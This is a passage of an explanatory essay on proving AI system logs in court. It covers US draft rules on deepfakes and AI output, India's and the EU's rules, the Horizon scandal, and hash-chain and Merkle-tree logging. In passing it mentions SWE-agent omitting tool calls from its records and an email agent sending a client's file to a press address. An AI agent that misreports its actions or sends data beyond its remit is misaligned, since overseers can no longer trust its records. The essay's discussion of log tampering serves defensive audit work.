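Suppose nobody at the firm recorded who could edit the log database between March and September, leaving a six-month gap in the chain of custody. Federal courts would usually still admit the log and let the jury decide how much the gap matters, a practice the Supreme Court described as normal in *Melendez-Diaz*. This practice follows from the low standard of Rule 901(a), which doesn't require the firm to rule out tampering. A reasonable jury could believe Mensah despite the gap.

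The firm can still lose the case because of the gap. The client's lawyer can ask Mensah how many people had administrator access, whether an edit would have left a trace, and whether any of those people stood to lose their jobs over the email. If she has no good answers, the jury may disregard the log.

But an opponent who shows only that tampering was possible tends to lose. In *DeMissie v. Ford* (2026), a man suing over a scuffle with casino guards accused the casino and the police of inserting fake speech into their recordings. He pointed to a jolt of 2.44 seconds in the casino's video. The casino submitted a forensic analyst's report, and the police submitted a declaration from their systems administrator that the department could not add footage. The man offered no rebuttal, and the court rejected his claim. He had the burden of proof on this point because he was asking the court to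 penalise the other side for damaging evidence. In *United States v. Martinez* (2026), a defendant claimed that wiretap recordings were fabricated and asked to inspect the original recording equipment. The court refused but left him free to make his argument to the jury.

Courts have long asked for a fuller account of custody for a bag of white powder than for a pistol with a serial number, because powders look alike. A plain text log is arguably more like the powder, because nothing in it would show that someone had retyped a line.

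New York's highest court went further in *Matter of M.S.* (2026). It held, by four votes to three, that a family court should not have admitted videos that appeared to show sexual abuse, even though the furniture in them matched the real room. The majority pointed to the technical skills of a person who had held the videos. The dissenting judges objected that nobody had produced evidence of fakery. The decision doesn't bind federal courts. If other courts applied its reasoning to logs, AI developers would have difficulty getting theirs admitted, because they hold their own records and have the skill to alter them.

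For now, US federal courts normally admit a log without hashes or signatures if a competent witness or certificate supports it. Hashes that an outsider has held since the entries were written make the log harder to attack after it is admitted. A firm that keeps its own records needs them most when the jury weighs the evidence.

### A required certificate in India and a presumption in the EU

In India, a plain log can be inadmissible. Section 63 of the Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam, the evidence law that took effect in July 2024, requires a certificate each time a party submits an electronic record as evidence. The prescribed form has one part for the person in charge of the device or the relevant activity and another for an expert. Both must enter the record's hash and name the algorithm that produced it. India's Supreme Court held in 2020, under a similar earlier law, that a copy was inadmissible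 without a certificate. The device's owner could avoid the requirement by bringing the original device to court and testifying about it. A party that could not get the certificate from whoever held the record could ask the judge to order one.

The Indian form still has boxes for the outdated formulas MD5 and SHA-1. Its larger limitation is that the hash can be made after someone has altered the log. If Mensah hashed her export in September, she could complete the form truthfully even if a colleague had rewritten the log in June.

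Under Article 41 of the European Union's 2014 regulation on electronic identification and trust services, a court presumes that a qualified electronic timestamp shows the correct date and time, and that the data attached to it has not changed since. A qualified timestamp comes from a provider that a national authority supervises and has put on an official list. The firm could send the provider a hash of its log every evening without revealing the log itself. An opponent who claimed that somebody had edited the March entries in June would then have to rebut the presumption. A court cannot reject other timestamps merely because they are electronic or unqualified, but those timestamps don't carry the presumption.

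The EU presumption covers only time and integrity. If the software named Alvarez when no one had clicked, a timestamp from the same evening would preserve the false entry unchanged.

### The draft rule on AI fabrication

Furman's committee has been working on a change to US law that would make custody matter more at the point of admission. Draft Rule 901(c) concerns evidence that one side says generative AI has fabricated, in whole or in part. It has two steps:

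1. The party challenging the item must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it is a fabrication. Simply calling it a deepfake achieves nothing.
2. If the challenger does so, the proponent has to persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic.

The second step replaces the low standard of Rule 901(a) with a higher one and gives the decision to the judge. According to the draft's explanatory note, testimony from a witness with knowledge will not ordinarily be enough at this step, because a good fake can deceive the witness too. Mensah's brief testimony would no longer suffice. The firm would want hashes from March, held by an outsider, or matching records from the mail gateway. Without them, a judge might well exclude a plain log.

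In September 2026 the committee's reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, proposed adding to the note a list of facts that could support a challenge. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, gives the eight:

- missing or odd metadata (the data about a file, such as when and on what device it was made)
- inconsistent timestamps
- unexplained edits or signs of compression
- the absence of the original file when a party offers something derived from it
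- gaps in the chain of custody that created an opportunity for tampering
- glitches in the sound or its synchronisation
- the proponent's known use of generative AI tools
- independent evidence that contradicts the item

As Brinsa observes, at most two of these concern what a person can see or hear in the item, and the rest concern its history and surroundings. In *Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield* (2025), a California judge noticed the robotic speech of a supposed witness on video. The metadata of one video also listed an iPhone 6 as the camera, though the plaintiffs' account required features that only much newer models have.

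#### Whether courts need it

There is little evidence that deepfakes are a common problem in federal courts. In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the federal courts, surveyed federal trial and bankruptcy judges, and 931 (45%) responded. Only 15 said that a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake, and 10 of those had seen it once. Even so, Capra told the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules that most respondents favoured a rule.

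The survey could count only the challenges that somebody made. Brinsa describes a federal indictment in Texas that rested on fabricated audiovisual material from an informant. Prosecutors later dropped the case without explanation, and the fabrication became known when a court sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. The committee learned of the case because a judge mentioned it in a survey response. Nobody has established that AI produced the material.

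Capra's main argument for the rule is that the present standard is too low once real evidence supports a challenge. In *Burnley v. Valentin* (2026), a defendant said that a recorded phone call was a deepfake, and the court accepted the recording because a witness recognised the voice. A cloned voice would fool such a witness. Edward Cheng, another evidence scholar, replies that no new rule is necessary. He expects jurors to trust recordings less as fakes become common, and to rely instead on the person who presents them. Capra objects that fakes could deceive many jurors in the meantime. For text logs, Cheng's argument is stronger than Capra's, because text has always been easy to fake and jurors have less to unlearn.

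#### Its status after October 2026

The committee discussed the draft with a panel of technical experts in Boston on 15 October 2026. Brinsa reports that OpenAI's policy counsel, Shira Anderson, told the judges she did not expect any scientific method to be able to detect AI images in the future. If she is right, courts will have to rely even more on where a file came from and who has held it.

Five days after the meeting, Brinsa still described the text as a working draft that the committee had not approved. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project on AI rules. Capra had calculated that the draft could take effect on 1 December 2028 at the earliest if the committee approved it for public comment in spring 2026. The committee did not approve it then, so on the same timetable the earliest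 date is now December 2029.

### Would the draft reach a disputed text log?

The draft's wording is broad enough to cover fabricated logs, because it applies to any "item of evidence" and its definition of generative AI covers systems that produce text. If the client had evidence that the firm used a chatbot to write false log entries, the firm would have to prove the log authentic under the higher standard.

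However, most ways of falsifying a log don't involve generative AI. An administrator can replace one name with another using a single command, and the draft would not apply. The client would have to rely on Rule 901(a) and argue to the jury. The committee has asked whether the rule should extend to all AI, but even that version would miss an edit made by hand. At least for text, it makes little sense for the standard of proof to depend on the forger's tool, because older tools work just as well.

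The draft would also not cover logs that were wrong from the start. Nobody fabricated anything when SWE-agent left tool calls out of its records. If the email agent's summary wrongly calls the attachment the public version, the summary is still authentic AI output. A court would have to address the error under the rules on reliability, or under the hearsay rules if Bellin's proposal were adopted.

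Some of Capra's eight facts apply well to logs. Inconsistent timestamps and custody gaps are as suspicious in a log as in a video, and a query export is always derived from other data. But another fact, the proponent's known use of generative AI tools, would count against every AI company in every case, so it can't help a judge tell a false log from a true one.

A bigger difficulty is that the challenger needs evidence before the judge will look into the matter, and most of that evidence is on the firm's servers. The client can't point to odd metadata in a database it has never seen. The defendant in *Martinez* was in a similar position when the court refused to let him inspect the recording equipment.

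The draft might therefore help AI companies more often than it hurts them. A user might sue over a harmful answer with only a screenshot as evidence. The company could claim that the user made the image with AI, and produce a server log that doesn't contain the conversation. That log is independent evidence contradicting the screenshot, so it could be enough for the first step. The user would then have to prove that the screenshot is more likely than not authentic, and might need the company's own records to do it.

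## Proving that the system behind a record works

A log can be genuine and unaltered but still wrong because the software that wrote it was faulty. The best-known example is Horizon, the accounting system that Britain's Post Office installed in its branches from 1999. The technology company Fujitsu supplied and maintained it.

Self-employed subpostmasters run most Post Office branches. Horizon recorded each sale, payment and delivery of cash, and used these entries to calculate how much cash and stock a branch should hold. If the subpostmaster counted less, the Post Office treated the difference as a shortfall and demanded the money. It also prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting.

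In October 2015 someone at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, tried to record the arrival of £8,000 in cash. The screen did not close after they pressed Enter, so they pressed it again, and Horizon recorded the same £8,000 four times. Its records showed that the branch had received £32,000, so £24,000 appeared to be missing. Fujitsu then found 112 cases of the same fault over about five years. Even if an outside party had held hashes of these entries from the moment Horizon wrote them, every hash would have matched, including those of the three false entries.

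### Section 69 and the presumption that replaced it

Before 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 barred prosecutors in England and Wales from using a computer-produced document to prove a fact unless they first showed that the computer had worked. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) quotes the section's two conditions. There had to be no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use of the computer had made the document inaccurate. The computer also had to have been operating properly, or with only faults that could not have affected the document.

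Prosecutors could meet these conditions without much technical evidence. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted a store detective's word that a shop's tills and computer had been working normally. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing section 69 without replacing it. The commission thought most computer errors were either easy to spot or caused by someone entering the wrong data.

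Since 2000, courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. If a defendant shows that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution has to prove that it worked. That is reasonable for a shop till, because customers soon complain about wrong totals. But a subpostmaster accused of theft could see only that the cash did not match the figure on the screen, and a theft would produce the same mismatch. The evidence that could show a software fault was held by Fujitsu, which supplied the system.

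The presumption took effect while the Post Office was still installing Horizon. Over the following years, faults in the system led to more than 900 wrongful convictions, according to Dillon's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal*. Parliament quashed hundreds of them by statute in May 2024.

### What the High Court found in 2019

In *Bates v Post Office*, a claim by about 550 people, most of them subpostmasters, the High Court examined Horizon itself. In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs had caused false shortfalls many times, and that the original version of Horizon, which branches used until 2010, was not "remotely robust". The two sides' technical experts agreed there was strong evidence of between 12 and 29 separate bugs that had left lasting errors in branch accounts.

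Fraser also found that Fujitsu's staff could insert, change or delete a branch's data without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years. In the original version of Horizon, a transaction that Fujitsu inserted could look as if somebody in the branch had made it. Nobody could reliably check afterwards who had done what. For the accounts with the widest access, the logs from before July 2015 showed when users had logged on and off, but not what they had done.

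Much of the evidence about bugs came from Fujitsu's own files. Fujitsu kept a Known Error Log, which described faults and how support staff should handle them, and separate tickets for individual incidents. The Post Office resisted handing over the log, arguing among other things that it was irrelevant and that Fujitsu controlled it. Once the claimants' expert could read thousands of these documents, he could connect shortfalls in particular branches with faults that Fujitsu had already recorded.

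Defendants in the criminal cases had not had that chance. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, stood trial in 2010 for stealing £74,000. Her lawyers repeatedly asked for records of Horizon's faults, but judges refused to order wider disclosure. Around that time, Post Office and Fujitsu staff met to discuss a bug that could remove a discrepancy from a branch's accounts but leave it in the Post Office's. They warned in a note of the meeting that the bug could affect court cases in which branches disputed Horizon's figures. Nobody told Misra's lawyers, and the jury convicted her. She went to prison while pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

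The presumption made it harder for her to get the records. Judges who assume that a computer works have little reason to order a search for its faults, and without one a defendant can hardly show that the computer didn't work.

Section 69 might not have protected her either. A Fujitsu engineer could have told the court that the computer was operating properly, and on most days that would have been true. The Dalmellington fault appeared only when someone pressed a key again at the wrong moment. The list of known faults would have helped her more than any general assurance that the computer worked.

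### Britain's unfinished review

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on whether to change the presumption. It proposed that any reform cover evidence that software generates but not evidence that a device merely captures or records.

| Generated, so inside the reform | Merely recorded, so outside it |
|---|---|
| Accounts from programs such as Horizon | Text messages, emails and social media posts |
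| Results of automated fraud or plagiarism detection | Digital photographs and video |
| Automated reports built from entries on handheld devices, for example in hospitals | Breathalyser readings |
| | Reports of data extracted from mobile phones |

Some of the entries in the right-hand column are odd. A breathalyser calculates its reading from a sensor's signal, and phone-extraction software interprets the files it finds, so either could contain a bug. The Ministry of Justice pointed out that courts use computer evidence in a great many driving cases and that any reform has to be workable. That is a fair reason not to require a full technical inquiry into the breathalyser in every case, but it has little to do with whether the reading is generated or recorded.

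PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, told the ministry that both section 69 and the presumption were outdated. Its examples included biometric systems that identify suspects and generative AI that writes witness statements. The outputs of such systems are uncertain even when nothing is broken. A face-matching program can work as designed and still name the wrong person, so asking whether the computer was "operating properly" misses the main risk.

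Other submissions drew on long experience of the Horizon cases. Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, referred the ministry to *Misunderstanding Digital-Computer Technology in Court*, an analysis he had written with two computer scientists of a subpostmaster's 2022 appeal. The software tester James Christie submitted a paper with a co-author, who claims in *Recommendations to government* that their short amendment to the law would pay for itself.

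Mason and Christie had earlier joined the barrister Paul Marshall and others in proposing a two-stage procedure. First, the party relying on a computer's output would disclose the system's known errors, its record of changes, and its security and audit reports. If these suggested that the output might be wrong, that party would have to prove that it was not. For AI records, this has a clear advantage over a certificate, because a developer usually has a list of reported bugs already, and producing it takes much less work than proving that a whole system is sound. The procedure works only if the developer's list is honest and reasonably complete.

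The ministry promised to publish a summary of the responses, but its consultation page still had none by September 2026, and the presumption remained in place. In July 2026 Sarah Sackman, the minister who had opened the review, set out separate plans for criminal disclosure, which covers what prosecutors hand over to the defence. She promised clearer guidance, better training and a special regime for complex cases (Sackman, 2026, *Correspondence from Sarah Sackman KC MP, Minister for Courts and Legal Services*). These plans might help a future defendant obtain an error log, but they would not change what courts assume about a computer.

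### Showing accuracy under US Rule 901(b)(9)

In US federal courts, the party offering a computer's output must first authenticate it. Under Rule 901(b)(9), the party can do so with evidence that describes a process or system and shows that it "produces an accurate result". This is only one way to meet the standard for authentication, which is low, and a certificate under Rule 902(13) can take the place of a witness.

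*United States v. Gafford* (2025), described in the papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), shows that a court may require little proof that a system works. A woman whose mail had gone missing posted an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, to her brother as a test, and it arrived. She then posted one to herself and tracked it to the defendant's home. She could not explain how the device worked, but the appeals court held that her testimony was a sufficient foundation. Capra comments that this works only under the low standard of Rule 901(b)(9). One successful test does not show how often a tracker gives the wrong location. Still, a random error would have been unlikely to place the AirTag at the home of a person accused of stealing mail, which supports the reading better than the test did.

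A court can also ask for more evidence. In *United States v. Gogic* (2025), prosecutors in a drug-trafficking case offered spreadsheets of messages from Sky ECC, an encrypted phone service that European police had intercepted. Their certificate stated only that the files came from a storage medium containing data that European authorities had collected. The defendant's experts argued that the data was not in its original form and that someone had changed it several times. The judge found that the certificate did nothing to establish where the information came from or whether it was reliable, and refused to admit the files without more evidence. Capra thinks the judge may have confused reliability with authentication, because no federal rule requires all evidence to be reliable.

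#### American Express and the eleven steps

The strictest well-known reading of the authentication rules comes from *In re Vee Vinhnee* (2005). American Express wanted a bankruptcy court to rule that a customer still owed it credit card debts despite the bankruptcy. The customer did not even come to the trial. American Express lost anyway, because its witness knew too little about the computers behind the account records, and a written declaration after the trial did not fill the gap. An appeals panel upheld the decision and adopted a foundation in eleven steps from the evidence scholar Edward Imwinkelried:

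1. The business uses a computer.
2. The computer is reliable.
3. The business has a procedure for entering data.
4. The procedure has built-in safeguards to ensure accuracy and identify errors.
5. The business keeps the computer in good repair.
6. The witness had the computer produce certain data.
7. The witness followed the proper procedure in doing so.
8. The computer was working at that time.
9. The witness recognises the exhibit as the output.
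10. The witness explains how they recognise it.
11. The witness explains any strange symbols or terms.

Mensah, the engineer who exported the email agent's log, could cover steps 6 to 11 in a few minutes. The fourth step is harder. The panel wanted to know who could get into the database and the program, how the business logged changes, what backups it made and how it audited the records. Its main concern was whether a record had changed since the business created it.

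That leaves the second step as the main test of accuracy, and a witness could try to satisfy it with one confident sentence. A Post Office witness could probably have gone through all eleven steps for Horizon without mentioning a bug. Most federal courts have not required all eleven. In the yacht case, Judge Grimm treated the full list as the most demanding approach and advised lawyers to prepare for it.

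### Rule 702 and the *Daubert* tests

Federal judges examine reliability much more closely when an expert testifies. Under Rule 702, the party calling the expert has to persuade the judge that, more likely than not:

- the expert's knowledge will help the jury
- the testimony is based on sufficient facts or data
- it is the product of reliable principles and methods
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

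*Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a morning sickness drug caused birth defects, gave judges questions to ask about a method. They can ask whether it can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, what its error rate is, whether there are standards for using it, and whether the field generally accepts it. A method doesn't have to do well on every question.

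Courts have already applied similar scrutiny to experts who use AI. In *Jackson v. NuVasive* (2025), a federal judge in Delaware excluded a damages expert's opinion, partly because he couldn't explain how a software tool had calculated a patent's importance. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York case, an expert had checked his figures with the chatbot Microsoft Copilot but couldn't remember what he had typed or what sources it had used. When the court tried Copilot, the same prompt gave a different value each time. Saving the prompt and answer would at least have let the other side see what the expert had asked.

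A system can also do well in testing for the wrong reason. Capra's memorandum to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules quotes an article by Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito about a program that seemed to have learned to recognise horses in photographs but was actually detecting a copyright tag that appeared only on the horse pictures. It would have kept scoring well on more pictures from the same collection. An error rate is therefore weak evidence of how a system performed in a particular case unless the test resembled that case, which is one reason to keep the test data as well as the result.

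Rule 702 applies to expert testimony, which leaves a gap when no expert testifies. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) describes Jeffrey Bellin's example of a police officer who tells the jury that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator. Bellin argues that no rule squarely prevents this.

### Draft Rule 707

#### The 2025 text and the objections

The federal committee responded to this gap by proposing a new Rule 707. It voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish a draft, with the Department of Justice opposed. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* explains that "machine-generated" evidence would have to meet the four conditions of Rule 702 if a party offered it without an expert and Rule 702 would have applied to the same conclusion from a human witness. One example was an AI report concluding that a doctor had missed a diagnosis.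 The draft exempted simple scientific instruments such as thermometers.

The committee then received more than 70 written comments, according to Baker Botts' *Federal Evidence Rulemaking on AI Hits Pause*, and held two hearings in January 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers’ Scrutiny* (2026) reported that several of the five witnesses at the first hearing had concerns.

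The most common complaint was that "machine-generated" was too broad. The American Association for Justice, which represents claimants' lawyers, feared that courts would apply the rule to location data and surveillance footage that they now routinely admit. Others objected to borrowing the test from Rule 702. One commenter in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) said that Rule 702 uses the vocabulary of human experts and asked the committee to write standards for machines. The papers for the second hearing, also titled *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026), include the concern that OpenAI might have to hand over its training materials or source code if a party relied on a product built on ChatGPT.

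The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argued that the rule would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. Parties could indeed see a rule that explains how to get AI output admitted without an expert as encouragement to try.

Litigators also disagreed about whether the problem existed yet. The Department of Justice sent a letter arguing that existing rules already covered AI evidence, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Other litigators warned that judges were already accepting such evidence at face value, and Furman reports that the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association saw this happening. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows, Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* supported the rule, arguing that AI output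 often serves the same purpose as expert testimony.

#### The redraft of May 2026

The committee rewrote the draft in response.

| | 2025 text | May 2026 redraft |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Machine-generated evidence equivalent to expert testimony | Only products of AI equivalent to expert testimony |
| How to prove reliability | Meet the conditions of Rule 702 | Ordinarily through an expert, with other proof in exceptional circumstances |
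| Warning to the other side | No requirement | Reasonable notice |
| Exemption | Simple scientific instruments | Facts a court can accept without proof because nobody could reasonably dispute them |

Under the redraft, output that meets the new Rule 707 would automatically be accurate enough for authentication under Rule 901(b)(9), but meeting Rule 901(b)(9) would not be enough for admission. Testimony like that about the AirTag might then no longer be enough for an AI system that did an expert's job.

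Under the explanatory note, a judge should consider whether the training data was representative of the people in the case, whether anyone validated the process in similar circumstances, whether independent evaluators have examined it, and whether the opponent has enough information about how it works. The judge should also review "what records the system keeps, what is deleted", and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. An incomplete audit trail could therefore keep AI output out of court. For example, if a company has deleted the version of a model that produced a score, nobody can run it again to see how often it errs.

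The note became stricter about systems that nobody can explain. In the version described in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025), a party could overcome the problem by showing how the developer trained the system and proving a low error rate, for instance with validation studies. The May 2026 redraft also requires the party to show the training "through an expert".

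#### Why the committee did not go ahead

On 7 May 2026 the committee agreed that it would have to publish the draft again before adopting it because the text had changed so much. It decided to wait because it wanted experts in technology and law to examine the draft first, at its October meeting in Boston.

Bellin wrote that month that the draft "did not survive its public comment period". The committee had not formally abandoned it, but Law360 reported that officials were moving towards shelving the AI project, so he may prove right. Like the deepfake draft, it could not take effect before December 2029. Until then, federal courts apply Rule 702 to experts who rely on AI, and mostly the low standard of Rule 901 when there is no expert.

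### Events and inferences in one log

The redraft would apply to only some entries in an AI log. Suppose the firm whose agent emailed a client's file to a press address had also used an AI classifier to score each attachment from 0 to 1 for the risk that it was confidential, and a second model to grade each action against the firm's policy.

| Entry for 6 March | Kind | How it could be wrong | Useful proof |
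|---|---|---|---|
| Time, 15:40:05 | Event | The clock was slow | The time on the mail gateway |
| Input, an employee's typed instruction | Event | The software cut off part of the text | A copy from the employee's computer |
| Tool call, "send email" | Event | The harness recorded a call that never ran | The gateway's record of the email |
| Risk score, 0.08 | Inference | The classifier had learned from other kinds of document | Its error rate on similar documents |
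| Automated grade, "follows policy" | Inference | The model misread the policy | Agreement with human reviewers on similar cases |

The events need less proof because an investigator can often check one entry on its own, for example by looking for the email on the gateway. No other machine recorded the true risk of the attachment, so the firm would have to show how often the classifier is right about files like this one. Under the redraft, the firm would have to prove reliability for the last two entries if it offered them in place of a specialist's opinion. Mensah's testimony would be enough for the first three.

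An entry's category also depends on what a party wants to prove with it. If the firm offers the score of 0.08 to show that the attachment was harmless, it is relying on the classifier's judgment. If the firm offers the score only to show that the agent received no warning before sending the file, the entry records an event. The classifier's accuracy then doesn't matter, but the firm still has to prove that the software recorded the score correctly.

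Some log entries that look like recorded events are inferences by a model. If the employee had dictated the instruction, the "input" in the log would be a speech-recognition model's transcript, which could be wrong. A car's log may list a pedal position measured by a sensor next to a label such as "driver inattentive" that an AI model inferred from camera images. Whoever exports the log should mark which entries came from a model, because readers may be unable to tell.

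Sorting entries into events and inferences does not establish whether a recorded event is true. Horizon's false shortfalls came from recorded deliveries and subtraction, with no AI involved, so the redraft would not have covered them. SWE-agent's missing tool calls were also events. The British proposal would cover Horizon's accounts, but a court might treat a list of tool calls as merely recorded data and decide that the proposal does not cover it. A party with a specific reason to doubt the log should be able to see its known faults, whether the entries are events or inferences. Inferences also need evidence of accuracy even before anyone finds a fault.

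### Whether the party offering AI output needs an expert

Capra concludes from cases such as *Jackson* that a party offering AI output without an expert should have to prove its reliability, just as an expert who relied on it would. Furman reports that some commenters on the 2025 draft went further and argued that only an expert should be able to supply that proof. The other side can question an expert about the training data and the error rate, but an operator who typed in a question and printed the answer may know nothing about either.

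Opponents reply that experts on complex AI systems are expensive, and that the richer party can use the requirement to wear down the poorer one. Other commenters think that unbiased validation tests can prove reliability without an expert. In an article that Capra's memorandum quotes, Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney support testing by citing two AI textbook writers, who ask whether you would rather fly in an untried aircraft with a detailed explanation of why it is safe, or in one that has completed 100 flights but comes with no explanation. But Feigenson and Carney also say that they know of no tests of generative AI good enough to satisfy *Daubert*, and that AI programs in the justice system have had little independent testing.

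The redraft nearly always requires an expert, since it allows other proof only in exceptional circumstances. But the expert might appear only at the hearing before the judge. Under Furman's draft note, a party could then show the output to the jury with no expert on the stand, and the note suggests that the judge warn jurors that machines make errors. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* asked the October meeting to consider whether anyone can meaningfully test such evidence at trial. An opponent can call its own expert, but it then has to pay to test the evidence, which the rule was supposed to let it do through cross-examination.

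The requirement could also favour AI companies. Suppose the firm's classifier had given the attachment a score of 0.92, and the client wanted to use that score to prove that the file was confidential. The client would need an expert on a system that only the firm's engineers have been able to study. If the client couldn't find one, the firm could keep the score from being used as proof of confidentiality, though the client could still offer it to show that the firm had been warned.

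A fairer rule would let a party rely on independent test results without an expert, as long as the other side could examine and challenge the tests. It would also require the company that runs the system to disclose its own tests and known faults when its opponent offers the output as evidence. The log would have to name the exact version of the classifier, because test results for version 7 may be weak evidence about a score from version 6.

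## Making a log tamper-evident

The version number in a log entry helps a court only if nobody has changed it since the software wrote it. A tamper-evident log lets an outsider detect such a change, but it can't prevent one.

Suppose the firm's agent made eight tool calls on 6 March, and the third was the email with the client's file. The original entry doesn't record anyone confirming the email. In June, after the client complains, an administrator adds the name "alvarez" as the person who confirmed it. If the log is a plain file, nothing in it shows the change. A hash made for court in September would only cover the altered entry, so the log has to be protected from March, when the entry is written.

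### Hash chains

The simplest protection is to link the entries. For each new record, the software joins the record to the hash of the entry before it and hashes the result:

```
h_i = H(h_{i-1} || r_i)
```

Here r_i is the record, h_i is its hash, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and the two bars mean that data is joined end to end. The first record has no predecessor, so the software starts from a fixed value, such as a row of zeros.

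If the administrator changes only the third record, anyone who recomputes h_3 gets a different value from the stored one. If the administrator replaces h_3 as well, h_4 stops matching, because the software computed it from the old h_3. Deleting, inserting or swapping entries in the middle of the log also breaks the links.

*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) presents a small Python library that builds a chain of this kind for AI-assisted work such as auditing. The library records each step (a source document, a search, a model's output, a person's sign-off) and which earlier steps it relied on, so a reviewer can trace a conclusion back to its sources. Nakrani made 2,000 random alterations, divided equally between edits, deletions, insertions and changes of order, and the library's check caught every one. Recording a step took about 22 millionths of a second, and checking a log of 100,000 steps took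 1.2 seconds.

None of those alterations included repairing the chain afterwards. The hash formula is public, so an administrator who can write to the file can change the third record and then recompute every hash from that point on. At the recording speed Nakrani measured, rebuilding a chain of 100,000 events would take about four seconds, and the result would pass every check. Nakrani acknowledges this gap and leaves the remedy, publishing the latest hash outside the log, to future work.

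### Keys that the machine destroys

A secret key makes it harder to hide a change to the log. A message authentication code (MAC) is a short value that a program computes from data and a secret key, so nobody can produce the right value without the key. But the logging machine needs the key to write entries, and an intruder who takes over the machine will find it.

In the late 1990s, two pairs of cryptographers worked out how to limit what the stolen key is good for. One design is in Bellare and Yee (2001), in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography*, first written in 1998. The other, from Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, works like this:

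1. The logging machine agrees a first key with a trusted machine elsewhere.
2. For each record, the logging machine extends the hash chain and computes a MAC of the new hash with the current key.
3. It hashes the current key to get the next one.
4. It destroys the old key.

An intruder who breaks in after entry 500 finds only the key for entry 501. Because nobody can reverse a hash, the intruder can't recover the earlier keys or forge a MAC for any earlier entry, a property called forward security. The trusted machine still has the first key, so it can compute all the later ones and check the whole log.

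This design protects the log well against an intruder but poorly against the firm itself. The firm runs the logging machine from the first entry, so it could copy the first key before the software destroys it and later use the copy to rebuild the whole log. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach object that such designs assume the log's keeper is honest until the break-in. They prefer to assume that the keeper may be dishonest from the start, which is also the safer assumption when an AI company defends a lawsuit with its own records.

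#### Cutting off the end

An intruder may want to delete only the last few entries, which could describe the break-in. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, call this a truncation attack. Suppose the trusted machine last collected the log at entry 400, and an intruder arrives at entry 500 and deletes everything after 450. The remaining entries all have valid hashes and MACs. The trusted machine can't distinguish the deletion from a period with no events, because events don't happen at regular intervals.

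Schneier and Kelsey had expected the trusted machine to notice deletions at its next contact. Their design does protect a properly closed log, because it ends with a final record that an intruder can't forge earlier in the file. But a chatbot's log may stay open for months. A firm could reduce the danger by closing its log and starting a new one every hour.

Ma and Tsudik also found that the intruder can rewrite entries if the trusted machine checks only the last MAC. The intruder changes some of the entries between 401 and 500, recomputes the hashes, and uses the stolen key to create a valid MAC for a new final entry. The final MAC passes the check, even though the older MACs no longer match their hashes. Checking each MAC separately would reveal the mismatch.

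To stop an intruder from removing entries from the end of a log, the machine can merge each new signature into one running signature for the whole log and erase the separate ones. To cut off the last fifty entries, an intruder would need the running signature from before they were added, which the machine has already overwritten. However, checking one entry then requires checking the entire log. A dishonest firm could also save an old copy of the running signature and go back to it later.

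### Merkle trees

All these designs become more useful once an outsider holds the latest hash. A hash chain is slow to check, because to prove that an old entry belongs to it, the firm has to send a hash for every later entry. Crosby and Wallach calculated that for a random entry in a log of 80 million events, the proof would average about 800 megabytes.

A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing the pairs together, until one hash is left. For the eight entries of 6 March it looks like this:

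```
                        root
                /                  \
             H1234                H5678
            /     \              /     \
          H12     H34          H56     H78
         /  \    /   \        /  \    /   \
        H1  H2  H3   H4      H5  H6  H7   H8
```

H3 is the hash of entry 3, H34 is the hash of H3 and H4 joined together, and so on. The root depends on all eight entries. The firm signs the root to produce the log head, a single value that commits the firm to every entry so far.

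#### Proving that entry 3 is in the log

Suppose the client holds the log head from March, and the firm shows it entry 3. To prove that the entry belongs to that log, the firm adds three hashes: H4, H12 and H5678. The client then does the following:

1. It hashes entry 3 to get H3.
2. It joins H3 and H4 and hashes them to get H34.
3. It joins H12 and H34 and hashes them to get H1234.
4. It joins H1234 and H5678, hashes them, and compares the result with the root.

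If the two match, entry 3 was in the log when the firm signed the head. This is called an inclusion proof. The client learns nothing about the other seven entries except their hashes.

If the firm shows the edited entry containing "alvarez", step 1 gives a different H3, and every later step gives a different hash too. To pass the check, the firm would have to find three other hashes that lead back to the old root, which nobody knows how to do with SHA-256.

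#### Proving that the log has only grown

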